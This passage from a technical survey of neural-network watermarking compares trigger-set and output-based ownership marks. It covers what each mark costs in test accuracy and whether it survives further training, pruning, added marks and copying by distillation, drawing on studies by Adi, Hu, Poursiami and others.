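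If β were 4, a query with a similarity of 0.9 would get the owner's label 66% of the time and one with a similarity of 0.3 less than 1% of the time. The surrogate learns that inputs of a certain kind tend towards the chosen class, so it also assigns that class to the secret images, which the thief never sent. The false labels go mainly to clients whose inputs resemble the triggers. Because the switch is random, the same query can also get a different label each time it is sent, which DAWN's hash prevents.

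On CIFAR-10, the service that Xu and colleagues marked scored 91.37%, compared with 90.74% for their version of DAWN. On images of 200 bird species, it scored 80.13%, compared with 82.40% to 82.67% for three marking methods that retrain the owner's model. When a thief took no precautions, the surrogate gave the owner's label for 65% of the triggers on CIFAR-10, compared with 49% for DAWN.

That last comparison is unfair to DAWN, which keeps a separate trigger set for each client, so honest clients' queries do not weaken the evidence against a thief who uses one account. Xu and colleagues assume that half of all queries come from thieves, and object that DAWN depends on this share being high. Their figures for DAWN mostly lie between 43% and 50%, as one would expect if a surrogate learned nearly all of its own false labels and the test also counted those given to other clients.

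Other recent work tries to avoid altering answers. *NWaaS* (2025) adds a key generator and a decoder that the owner trains to read a mark from the unmodified model's outputs, so clients receive exactly what the model produced. *CREDIT* (2026) seeks a certified ownership test for surrogates, with a mathematical guarantee of the test's reliability.

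## What the mark costs in test accuracy

If a service falsifies a fraction r of its answers, its accuracy falls by about r times its original value, and the owner chooses r. There is no such formula for the loss when the owner trains the mark into the model. Customers almost never send the secret trigger inputs, so any loss they notice is a side effect of training the model on those inputs.

### The triggers themselves and the spill-over

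A marked model gives false answers on its triggers, but this costs almost nothing. Adi and colleagues bound the cost in their proof that marking preserves the model's function. Let n be the number of triggers and |D| the number of possible inputs. If the model is wrong on every trigger and on at most a share ε of the other inputs, its overall error is at most

ε + n/|D|

The number of possible photographs is so large that n/|D| is practically zero. Even if we count only a million pictures that customers actually send, and all 100 triggers are among them, the loss is 0.01 percentage points. Abstract triggers cause no loss because they have no correct label.

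The larger risk is spill-over, where learning the false labels changes the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The proof does not limit spill-over, because it assumes the marked model's error outside the trigger set is still at most ε. Only experiments can show whether training produces such a model. Test sets contain no triggers, so a measured loss of test accuracy is either spill-over or chance.

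The simplest hyperdimensional classifier, which represents each class by the sum of its training vectors, shows how spill-over arises. Suppose the owner adds R copies of each trigger vector h*ₖ to a class. Before the classifier adjusts for the length of the sum, the score of that class for an ordinary input h changes by

R · Σₖ ⟨h, h*ₖ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular and large when they point the same way. A trigger therefore shifts the prediction for h towards the owner's chosen class if it resembles h, and has no effect if it is perpendicular to h. No such formula exists for a deep network, but its triggers and ordinary inputs also share parameters.

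### The first measurements

Adi and colleagues compared marked and unmarked networks on three collections of photographs:

| Test accuracy | Unmarked | Marked from scratch | Marked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | Not reported |

On CIFAR-10 the marked networks look slightly better than the unmarked one, which is probably luck. An accuracy a measured on N images has a standard error of

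√(a(1 − a)/N)

An accuracy of 93.5% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. The difference in accuracy between a network with the mark and one without it would have a standard error of 0.35 points if the two made their mistakes independently. In practice they tend to fail on the same images, which makes the standard error smaller. If exactly one of the two networks were right on 500 of the images, it would be about 0.22 points. But two training runs of the same network also differ in accuracy by chance, and testing on more images doesn't remove that variation.

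Neither the gain of 0.39 points nor the losses on CIFAR-100 are therefore evidence that the mark affects accuracy. The standard error of a single accuracy measurement on CIFAR-100 is 0.44 points. These figures are most useful for ruling out large losses. Ignoring variation between training runs, a true loss of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-100 results are compatible with a loss of 1.5 points.

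Adi and colleagues expect accuracy to fall if the trigger set is too large, and they note that a network can hold only a limited number of trigger sets before its accuracy suffers. An owner who wants to prove ownership in public several times needs several sets, because each proof reveals one.

### Which triggers cost more

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) covers 11 schemes on five datasets. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for six of them:

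| Trigger | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures, random labels | −0.04 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Outside images, one label | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | +0.59 | +0.14 |
| Stamped images | −0.21 | −0.28 | +0.12 | −0.74 | −0.66 |
| Images with added noise | −0.02 | −0.13 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.40 |
| Images near the decision boundary | +0.15 | +2.18 | −1.18 | −0.14 | −0.59 |
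| Relabelled images, exponential weighting | +0.01 | −0.49 | −0.35 | −0.60 | −0.84 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the averages over the five datasets are more informative. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 points with abstract pictures and fell by 0.45 with relabelled images, as one would expect if triggers that resemble ordinary inputs cause more spill-over. But exponential weighting also changes how the network uses its weights, so the triggers may not explain the whole difference. Average accuracy also rose by 0.23 points with noisy images, which doesn't fit the pattern.

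Lukas and colleagues found somewhat larger losses. Nearly all of the 11 schemes they tested lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The exception, a scheme that hides bits in the network's internal activations, lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than three points.

### How accuracy changes with trigger exposure

In October 2026, Poursiami and colleagues measured the loss in test accuracy with 50 triggers and a trigger exposure of 1%. They used two hyperdimensional classifiers, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, which update only after a mistake. Both learned nearly all the triggers. AdaptHD lost at most 0.13 percentage points on any of the four datasets. OnlineHD's largest loss was 0.58 points, on spoken letters, where its accuracy fell from 93.29% to 92.71%, about nine fewer correct answers on the 1,559 test recordings. The conventional neural networks in the study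 lost at most 0.34 points.

These figures are averages over three training runs and still vary a good deal by chance. On the phone-sensor data, the marked OnlineHD classifier was 2.04 points more accurate than the unmarked one. Fifty random vectors with random labels are unlikely to have improved it that much, so a loss of half a point could easily be due to chance too.

The single-pass classifier, which adds up all its training examples once, also kept its accuracy at 1% exposure, but only because it had not learned the mark. It needs many more copies of each trigger to do so. At 50% exposure on the clothing images, each of the 50 triggers appeared 432 times alongside 43,200 clean images, so triggers made up a third of the examples in the class sums, but the mark still failed the test at the 0.1% level.

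*HDMark*, a November follow-up by Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), reports how much test accuracy the single-pass classifier loses when it carries a trigger set. The table lists these losses beside the exposures from the October study. The two studies split the data differently, so the losses and exposures may not correspond exactly.

| Dataset | Exposure, October | Accuracy lost, November (points) | Marked models that passed at the 0.1% level, November |
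|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters | 7.5% | 0.63 | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.62 | 3 of 5 |
| Phone motion sensors | 25% | 8.29 | 2 of 5 |
| Clothing | 50% | 4.18 | 1 of 5 |

The difference between the classifiers comes from how they treat a trigger they have already learned. AdaptHD and OnlineHD stop adjusting for it once they give the owner's label, so extra copies do not reduce accuracy further. The single-pass classifier adds every copy, and each one also affects how it classifies ordinary inputs. Exposure is therefore a poor predictor of the accuracy loss unless one also knows how the model learns. Deep networks behave like AdaptHD and OnlineHD in this respect, because the training loss on a trigger, and with it the size of the adjustment, shrinks as the network learns the label.

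### Changed answers that test accuracy misses

A model can change many of its answers and keep the same test accuracy if it gains about as many correct answers as it loses. In *HDMark*, Poursiami and colleagues counted how often a marked classifier agreed with its unmarked counterpart. For AdaptHD and OnlineHD, marking changed between 3% and 14% of the answers but lowered accuracy by at most 0.81 points.

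The largest change was in OnlineHD on the clothing images, where 14.2% of the answers differed and accuracy fell by 0.40 points. Up to 7.3% of the test images may have gone from a right answer to a wrong one, and up to 6.9% the other way. Some of the changes may instead have been from one wrong answer to another. Changed answers matter to a customer whose product depends on particular answers of the old model.

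It is unclear how much of this the triggers cause. Retraining a model without a mark can also change its answers, so a fair comparison would include how often two unmarked models from different training runs disagree.

*HDMark* proposes a mark that needs no retraining. The owner adds a secret vector to the finished vectors of half the classes and subtracts it from the rest. The secret vector is random and has 10,000 components, so its cosine with any input is typically only about 0.01. It is also only 1% to 5% as long as the class vector, so it barely changes the scores. At least 99.6% of answers stayed the same, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.05 points. The owner has to read a suspect model's class vectors to find the mark, so the mark can't replace a trigger set when the model is available only through an online service.

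Test accuracy also doesn't measure the weakness that *Reliable Model Watermarking* describes, in which marked models answer natural inputs correctly but are easier to fool with small, deliberate distortions.

### Why marks that survive copying cost more

Jia and colleagues argue that a network uses spare capacity to learn ordinary triggers separately from its task. The triggers therefore hardly reduce test accuracy, but a thief who copies only the task tends to lose the mark. Designs that tie the mark to the task reduce this separation.

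Hu and colleagues compared several designs with the same type of network on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 training runs. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 categories.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 75.6% | 96.2% |
| Stamped photographs | 94.2% | 74.6% | 96.2% |
| Abstract pictures | 94.1% | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Class-feature watermark | 93.7% | 73.4% | 91.8% |
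| Entangled watermark | 91.5% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 76.9% | 59.9% | Not tested |

The averages suggest that the abstract pictures cause a small but real loss of accuracy, 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, which Adi and colleagues could not have detected with single runs. The entangled watermark lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.2 on Caltech-101. *MEA-Defender* (2024) describes a mark whose triggers resemble the task's own examples both as inputs and in the features the network computes. That mark lowered accuracy by 17.7 points on CIFAR-10.

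Jia and colleagues report a much smaller loss for entangled watermarks, averaging 0.81 points over six combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.82% to 85.41%. Most of the average comes from a residual network trained on clothing images, which lost 3.31 points, while the other five combinations lost 0.31 on average. The comparison networks also carried a mark, embedded in the ordinary way, so these figures measure only the additional accuracy lost to entanglement. The CIFAR-10 network lost little accuracy, but its mark was also weak.

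Xiao and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 1.5% for entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, about half of what Hu and colleagues found. In the 2021 comparison of 11 schemes, networks with entangled watermarks were up to 6.33 points more accurate than unmarked ones. The watermark is unlikely to have caused this gain, and the unmarked networks were probably trained less well.

Two teams with rival designs agree that MEA-Defender greatly reduces accuracy. Xiao and colleagues measured a loss of over 10% on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to its complicated training objective. They found a similar loss for the margin-based method of Kim and colleagues, which they attribute to its working poorly with data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph. When they trained a network marked this way a little further with augmentation, its accuracy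 rose from 73.77% to 82.50%. This suggests that some of the loss came from the training method and not from the false labels. However, the extra training also removed the mark, so the recovery does not prove that the problem with augmentation caused the whole loss.

An owner can trade accuracy against the strength of the mark by changing the settings. Jia and colleagues trained many networks with randomly chosen settings and plotted accuracy against mark strength. On clothing images, each further gain in accuracy weakened the mark more than the last. On spoken commands, many settings produced almost no mark, but a few gave a strong one with little loss of accuracy. Finding those few takes many training runs, which is practical for a small network but much less so for a large one.

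### One wrong label or many

The experiment of Hu and colleagues with 250 rotated CIFAR-10 photographs from one class shows the effect of the labels separately. The results are averages over three runs, with a weight λ of 0.1 on the trigger loss:

| Labels | Test accuracy | Loss (points) | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 93.83% | | 9.20% |
| One fixed wrong label | 82.52% | 11.31 | 95.47% |
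| Random labels | 91.55% | 2.28 | 92.27% |

The weight helps to explain why the fixed label did so much damage. If the clean training set had the usual 50,000 photographs, a λ of 0.1 made the 250 triggers count as much as 5,000 of them, the number in one class. Training therefore pushed the network as strongly to give this class the wrong label when rotated as to give it the right one when upright, and the easiest solution may have been to distinguish less between rotated and upright photographs.

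Accuracy also fell outside that class. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so errors on that class alone could have lowered accuracy by at most 10 points. At least 1.31 points of the loss must have come from the other nine classes. Some of it plausibly came from photographs of the class that supplied the wrong label, since the network had to change how it recognised that class too.

Random labels reduced test accuracy less, but still by over four times as much as the abstract pictures did in the other comparison, perhaps because rotated photographs share so many features with ordinary ones. The two experiments also used different numbers of triggers, so the comparison is only rough.

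### What the information bound limits

Hu and colleagues see these losses as the result of a "capacity crisis", in which a single label has too little room for both the correct class and the owner's mark. They support this with their bound on the information in a label, where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct label, Y_w the owner's label and C the number of classes:

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y)

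The proof takes two lines:

I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y) = I(Ŷ; Y, Y_w)

I(Ŷ; Y, Y_w) ≤ H(Ŷ) ≤ log C

The first line is the chain rule, which adds the information the answer gives about the correct label to the information it gives about the owner's label once the correct label is known. In the second line, H(Ŷ) is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is beforehand. An answer can't give more information than its entropy, which is at most log C when there are C possible answers. Subtracting I(Ŷ; Y) from both sides gives the bound.

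With ten equally common classes, a label can carry 3.32 bits. If a model is right 94% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other classes, it uses 2.80 of those bits for the correct class, leaving at most 0.52 bits per answer for a mark. A model that was always right would have no bits left for a mark, because its answer would depend only on the correct label.

This limits an owner who wants to read the mark from inputs that the model must also classify correctly. A small secret trigger set avoids the problem, because the mark requires wrong answers only on those inputs.

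The bound also explains the labelling experiment poorly. When all 250 triggers have the same wrong label, that label is a constant, so the network's answers to the triggers can't contain information about it. I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y) is then zero, and the bound requires no loss of accuracy. Random labels carry far more information, so they should have lowered accuracy more if a shortage of capacity caused the losses. Instead, the fixed label lowered it about five times as much.

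Resemblance between triggers and ordinary inputs explains the results better. The network must give different labels to inputs that it represents similarly, and some of the false labels spread to ordinary inputs. The trade-off could still be hard to avoid in practice, because a mark seems to need some of that resemblance to survive copying. The evidence for this trade-off is experimental, and the bound does not prove it.

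### Hiding the mark below the top answer

TOPMark, by Hu and colleagues, stores one secret bit per trigger. It leaves the top answer correct and puts the mark in the probabilities of the other classes. The owner makes the triggers by altering training examples, such as by rotating photographs or replacing words with synonyms. A hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key divides the classes into two groups. The decoder excludes the top answer and reads the bit from which group has the higher average probability. Training adds the error in these bits, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss.

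Suppose the model gives a rotated photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat", 0.02 for "horse", 0.02 for "deer" and 0.01 for "frog". The key puts cats and frogs in group 1 and horses and deer in group 0. Without "dog", the average probability is 0.03 for group 1 and 0.02 for group 0, so the bit is 1. The network could store a 0 instead by moving some of the probability from "cat" to "horse", and its answer would still be "dog".

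The decoder compares averages, so it works with however many probabilities the service returns, as long as both groups are represented. It has no adjustable parameters, so a dishonest claimant can't train it to find a mark in somebody else's model.

Test accuracy fell by 0.0 to 0.3 points on six datasets of images, text and shopping records. It stayed at 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 75.6% on CIFAR-100. The largest loss was on newsgroup posts in 20 categories. Rotated photographs had lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points in the labelling experiment, so much of that loss probably came from forcing the network to give a false top answer.

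TOPMark needs more triggers for the same confidence, because an independent model matches each bit half the time. It also needs the suspect service to return probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that the top three probabilities were enough on the two datasets where they varied the number, but whoever runs a stolen copy can return only the top label.

Test accuracy would not measure whether the watermark changes the probabilities a model gives to classes below the top one on ordinary inputs. Such changes hardly matter for sorting a photo album, but a doctor who uses the second and third most likely diagnoses would want to know about them.

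### Keeping the mark outside the network

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, avoid spill-over by not teaching the network any false labels. They add a branch to the service that runs the model. The branch checks every query and returns a statement of ownership if it finds a trigger. All other queries get the network's original answer.

The triggers rely on a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message. For a language model, the owner computes the tag of an ordinary prompt, converts it into tokens (the word pieces that the model reads) and appends them to the prompt. The branch then separates the tag from the prompt and uses the key to check whether they match.

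With a 512-bit tag, a random ending has a 2⁻⁵¹² chance of passing the check. Zhao and colleagues prove that anyone who could trigger the branch without the key could also forge the authentication code, which cryptographers consider infeasible. Honest customers therefore lose no accuracy, apart from this negligible chance. The check takes about 0.014 milliseconds, while verifying a common type of digital signature would take over 50 times as long. The tag makes the query conspicuous, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it adds about 33 tokens of gibberish to the prompt.

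The guarantee holds because the mark is outside the network, but this also limits what the owner can prove with it. A thief who copies the network's parameters can leave out the branch, and Zhao and colleagues exclude attackers with that access. They consider instead an app developer who pays for access to a model and presents it as their own, or who advertises a famous model and secretly uses a cheaper one. In both cases the model's owner can send a trigger through the app and see whether it reaches the genuine service.

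## Whether the mark survives retraining and copying

A mark stored in the network's parameters is copied with them, so a thief cannot simply leave it out, as they could the separate branch of Zhao and colleagues. But they can train the stolen model further, prune it, or train a new model on its outputs. The ownership claim then depends on how many of the owner's labels for the trigger set the altered model or the copy still returns.

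### Why a memorised exception fades

The owner trains the network on the triggers repeatedly, which corrects any drift in its answers to them. A thief who continues the training doesn't have the triggers, so nothing corrects the drift when adjustments for ordinary photographs change parameters that the triggers depend on. A trigger loses its label once the accumulated drift exceeds the margin by which that label outscored the others. Ngo and colleagues see this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old task while it learns a new one.

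Hu and colleagues prove that if the triggers never overlap with ordinary inputs, some internal representation is as good as any for the task and contains no information about the owner's labels. One way to get such a representation is to start with one that suits the task and make it constant on the triggers alone, which leaves every ordinary answer unchanged. So a good model without the mark exists, but they do not prove that further training leads to it.

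Using triggers that are unlike ordinary inputs can also protect a mark. When a hyperdimensional classifier corrects a mistake on an ordinary input h, the score of a trigger h* changes by roughly η⟨h, h*⟩, where η is the learning rate. This change is close to zero if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Poursiami and colleagues continued training AdaptHD and OnlineHD on fresh data, which turned the class vectors by up to 24 degrees on average. Every model still passed the test at the 0.1% level, with averages of 42 to 50 matches out of 50. Their small conventional networks averaged at least 49.7 matches.

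The same team also tested whether hardware errors erase the mark, by running AdaptHD on a chip with too little voltage and too fast a clock. At settings where the errors cut test accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, the models still averaged at least 25 matches. The mark disappeared only when the chip ran so fast that accuracy fell to about 20% or the program hung.

### The first evidence, from 2018

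Adi and colleagues found that marks trained in from scratch last longer. They also tested transfer learning, in which someone adapts a trained network to a different task. Trigger accuracy was 72% after they adapted a CIFAR-10 network to STL-10, another ten-class dataset, and 24% after they adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10.

A model that matches 24 of 100 trigger labels would fail the paper's own Verify procedure at a tolerated error rate of 0.07, but an independent model would be very unlikely to match that many by chance. With random labels from ten classes, the probability of 24 or more matches is 4 × 10⁻⁵. This experiment used labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which lowers the probability to about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

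A network adapted from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10 has only ten outputs, so it cannot return ImageNet labels. To count matches against those labels, the owner has to put the original output layer back, which requires access to the model's parameters. The inner layers had kept a good part of the mark, but a test that used only the adapted model's answers would not have found it.

### Five schemes under further training

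Ngo and colleagues compared five ways of embedding a mark, including Adi and colleagues' method and entangled watermarks. They used 200 triggers in a ResNet-18 and in a vision transformer, and set aside 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images for retraining. Retraining lowered trigger accuracy under all five schemes, and none was consistently better. Triggers that all had the same label usually lasted longer than triggers with different labels, especially in the transformer.

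Trigger accuracy sometimes recovered, in some cases to 100%, when the team trained the weakened models again on the owner's original photographs, without any triggers. The recovery was clearest when the triggers were pictures of house numbers and weakest when they were photographs stamped with text. The team attributes the recovery to mild retraining leaving the parameters in the same valley of the loss as before, so that training on the original data moves them back towards the lowest point, where the model also fits the triggers.

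An owner could use this recovery as evidence only if an impartial judge retrained the suspect model, or if the owner retrained it through a service that lets customers fine-tune. Ngo and colleagues argue that only a marked model would become more accurate on the triggers. A judge would still have to retrain several unmarked models in the same way to learn how often they improve too.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

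Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to end the cycle in which each new mark lasts only until someone devises a better attack. Their method, described in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, guarantees a minimum trigger accuracy after any change to the parameters up to a certain size.

Write f(θ) for the trigger accuracy of a network with parameters θ. The owner adds random noise G to all the parameters, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, measures f(θ + G), and repeats this many times. Let hₚ(θ) be the p-th percentile of the results, so that h₅₀(θ) is the median. The guarantee is

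h₅₀(θ + δ) ≥ hₚ(θ), with p = Φ(−ε/σ), for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When σ = 1 and ε = 1, p is about 16%. Suppose 84% of the noisy copies of the original network return at least 51% of the owner's labels, so 16% return fewer. A thief who changes the parameters by less than 1 shifts the distribution of noisy copies by less than one standard deviation, which cannot raise the probability of any event from 16% to more than 50%. At least half of the noisy copies of the altered network therefore still return at least 51% of the labels.

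Bansal and colleagues embed the mark by training the network on the triggers while adding noise to its parameters. For stamped CIFAR-10 photographs, the guaranteed trigger accuracy was 100% up to a distance of 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. Raising σ to 1.2 increased the guaranteed accuracy at a distance of 1.0 to 98%, but lowered test accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2%, compared with 89.3% for an unmarked network.

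Real retraining soon moves the parameters outside the certified radius. In the first pass through the CIFAR-10 data, they moved by 2 to 3 at a low learning rate and by 19 to 20 at a higher one. A larger radius would not necessarily help, because a change of 1.8 in the most harmful direction already reduces test accuracy to 8.4%, and a guarantee beyond that distance would have to cover ruined models too. Retraining can move the parameters ten times as far without ruining the model because it moves them in directions that preserve the task. Most of the models a thief might end up with therefore lie outside the guarantee.

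The guarantee also covers only the median trigger-set accuracy over noisy copies of the network, which nobody can compute without the parameters. After 50 passes of further training on CIFAR-10, that median was still 100%, but the network's ordinary answers matched only 9 to 11% of the trigger labels, slightly fewer than the 14 to 17% for a conventional mark. When the thief retrained the stolen network on its own top labels, its ordinary answers matched 81% of the trigger labels with the certified mark and 30% with the conventional one. When that attack also used regularisation, which penalises large parameters, the certified median fell to 0%.

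### Pruning as a game

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, ask how much a rational thief would prune. The thief removes a share k of the neurons without knowing the triggers. In the model, trigger accuracy then falls from W to at most

W · e^(−ak) + r

where a measures how effectively pruning hits the mark and r is a remainder that pruning cannot remove. Let β be the value the thief places on weakening the mark, α the accuracy lost per unit of pruning and c the effort. The thief maximises

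βW(1 − e^(−ak)) − (α + c)k

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (1/a) · ln(βWa / (α + c)) if βWa exceeds α + c. Otherwise, pruning isn't worthwhile.

In their experiment, pruning 5% of the neurons lowered trigger accuracy from 90.4% to 85.0% and test accuracy from 79.5% to 78.9%. They report that the formula's best share, 2.1%, agrees with the measured best share, 2.0%. But for six of the 12 parts of the network they list, the formula gives 50%, while the best measured share was 3%.

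The payoff also fits an ownership dispute badly, because it rewards the thief for every point of trigger accuracy removed. A drop from 90% to 88% would not change any verdict. Only a drop below the threshold helps the thief, and trigger accuracy never came close to it in these experiments. Huang and colleagues call the formula a lower bound on what remains, but it is an upper bound, so it guarantees the owner nothing. They also conclude that sparser marks are more robust, although they assume that concentrating a mark in fewer neurons makes it easier to prune.

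### Adding a second mark

A thief can also embed their own trigger set in the stolen model. When Poursiami and colleagues tested this, their conventional networks kept 49 to 50 of the owner's 50 labels and learned 19 to 32 of the thief's. Both marks passed the test, so the dates of the commitments would have to show which came first.

Hyperdimensional classifiers store everything they learn in one vector per class, and a second mark disturbs them more. AdaptHD and OnlineHD learned at least 48 of the thief's labels, while the owner's matches mostly fell to between 20 and 38. The worst case was OnlineHD on phone-sensor data, where the owner's mark failed verification at the 0.1% level in all three runs, but test accuracy also fell by 25 points.

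Poursiami and colleagues conclude that a thief cannot erase the owner's mark this way without ruining the model, but one of their results weakens that conclusion. On the same sensor data, AdaptHD lost only 1.2 points of accuracy on average, and the owner's mark failed at the 0.1% level in one run out of three, though it still passed at the 1% level.

### How current marks compare

Hu and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, attacking 20 marked models of each kind using a fifth of the original training data. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 models that the test still identified as marked at a false positive rate of 5%. It also shows the marked model's accuracy before the attack, compared with 94.6% for an unmarked model.

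| Mark | Test accuracy | Further training | Pruning, then training | Adversarial pruning | Distillation | Average, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures (Adi) | 94.1% | 20% | 100% | 95% | 20% | 64.5% |
| Entangled | 91.5% | 60% | 95% | 100% | 80% | 80.5% |
| Certified, read from answers | 92.4% | 45% | 90% | 95% | 45% | 62.3% |
| Certified, read with parameters | 92.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 88.6% |
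| MEA-Defender | 76.9% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Class-feature | 93.7% | 100% | 55% | 90% | 100% | 79.5% |
| TOPMark | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

Adversarial pruning removes the neurons that react most strongly to small harmful changes in the parameters. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of the stolen one. The averages also include CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, except for MEA-Defender, which the team did not test on Caltech-101.

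TOPMark, which hides its bits in the probabilities below the top answer, clearly performs best and causes almost no loss of accuracy. Among the marks that a judge can read from top labels alone, the class-feature watermark offers the best balance on CIFAR-10, but on Caltech-101 the test detected it in none of the models after pruning. MEA-Defender survived distillation on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

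With 20 models per entry, the percentages are rough. A result of 20% means four models out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A false positive rate of 5% is also much too high for an accusation, so these figures are more useful for ranking the marks than for predicting success in court.

The results also depend on how hard the attacker trains the model. Hu and colleagues describe early marks as extremely fragile under both pruning and further training. Yet in their own test, all the models marked with abstract pictures were still recognisable after pruning followed by further training, while only 20% were after further training alone, so the two attacks must have differed in strength. A weaker attack may also explain why the small networks of Poursiami and colleagues kept nearly every label.

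Some attacks ruin the model's accuracy as well as the mark. On CIFAR-100, the TOPMark models had an accuracy of 75.6% before any attack, 68.8% after further training and 14.9% after adversarial pruning. An owner gains little from recognising a model this inaccurate, because a thief would have no reason to deploy it.

Someone running a stolen copy can also add noise to the scores that the model converts into probabilities. TOPMark compares the average scores of two groups of classes, and averaging cancels much of the noise. If the noise on each score is independent with variance σ², the difference between the averages has variance σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups. This is 0.45σ² for nine classes split into four and five, and about 0.04σ² for 99 classes split almost evenly. The smaller variance with more classes fits the finding that the mark withstood noise better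 on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

### Copies trained on the model's answers

A surrogate trained from random parameters starts without the mark and can learn it only from the answers in its training data.

Poursiami and colleagues found that marks with triggers from outside the task disappeared in every family of models they copied. They trained 48 surrogates to copy three hyperdimensional classifiers and a conventional network on four datasets, using only the top label of each answer. The surrogates agreed with the originals on 85 to 99% of inputs and lost between 0.9 and 6.8 points of accuracy. None passed the ownership test, even at the 1% level. On the ten-class datasets, they averaged 4.0 to 5.3 matches out of 50, compared with 5 expected by chance.

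Some of the copies that Ngo and colleagues made kept the mark. A copy of a ResNet-18 marked in the ordinary way labelled 18% of the house numbers as the owner had chosen, and a copy of one with an entangled mark labelled 69% that way. The figure was 96.5% for a copy of a vision transformer whose mark the team had trained to withstand small worst-case changes to the parameters. With stamped photographs, it was only 1.5 to 8.5% in every case.

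The difference is probably due in part to the labels. All the triggers in this experiment were labeled "airplane", so the surrogate could have learned a general tendency to give that label instead of learning each of the 200 triggers separately. The thief also had the owner's training photographs, which is a generous assumption. Because the triggers share one label, the percentages are evidence of copying only when compared with results from unmarked models.

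Hu and colleagues' experiment with 250 rotated photographs supports this explanation. After distillation, the surrogates returned 47% of the owner's labels when all the triggers shared one wrong label, and 13% when the labels were random. An independent model would match at least 13% of the random labels about 6% of the time. The shared label had probably affected the original model's answers to ordinary inputs, which a surrogate learns from. Further training erased the shared label almost completely, reducing the match rate to 10%.

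Ngo and colleagues also tried to restore the mark in surrogates by training them on the original photographs, but this failed. A surrogate reaches its parameters by a different route, so it has no earlier minimum of the loss nearby to return to.

### How well surrogates learn a service's false labels

When a service marks its answers, the false labels are already in the thief's training data, so missing queries are not a problem. The surrogate must still memorise those labels, and the thief controls its training.

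Szyller and colleagues trained surrogates on the complete training set for each task, with correct labels except for 250 false ones. They varied network size and two common forms of regularisation, which discourages memorising the training data. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Each cell of the table gives test accuracy, then trigger accuracy, both measured when test accuracy was highest during training.

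| Task and parameters | Plain training | Regularised training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 62,000 | 11%, 14% | 96%, 98% | Weight decay |
| Digits, 684,000 | 97%, 98% | 51–53%, 9–11% | Dropout |
| Traffic signs, 669,000 | 89%, 95% | 71%, 17% | Weight decay |
| CIFAR-10, 6 million | 79%, 92% | 75–77%, 25–35% | Dropout |
| CIFAR-10, 6 million | 79%, 92% | 72%, 32% | Weight decay |
| CIFAR-10, 21 million | 90%, 99% | 89%, 100% | Weight decay |
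| Assorted objects, 21 million | 73%, 93% | 49–59%, 22–36% | Dropout, in a different network |

The smallest digit network learns neither the task nor the mark well under plain training, but with weight decay it learns both almost perfectly. Its training must have failed for some reason other than capacity, so the experiment provides little evidence for Szyller and colleagues' conclusion that a network too small for the mark is also too small for the task. The large networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs kept most of the mark regardless of regularisation.

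They also write that regularisation reduced trigger accuracy to between 20 and 35% in several cases while test accuracy stayed high. The table shows this mainly for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. With the stronger dropout setting, its test accuracy was 77%, two points below plain training, and its trigger accuracy was 25%. In most other cases where the mark weakened, the surrogate also became much less accurate.

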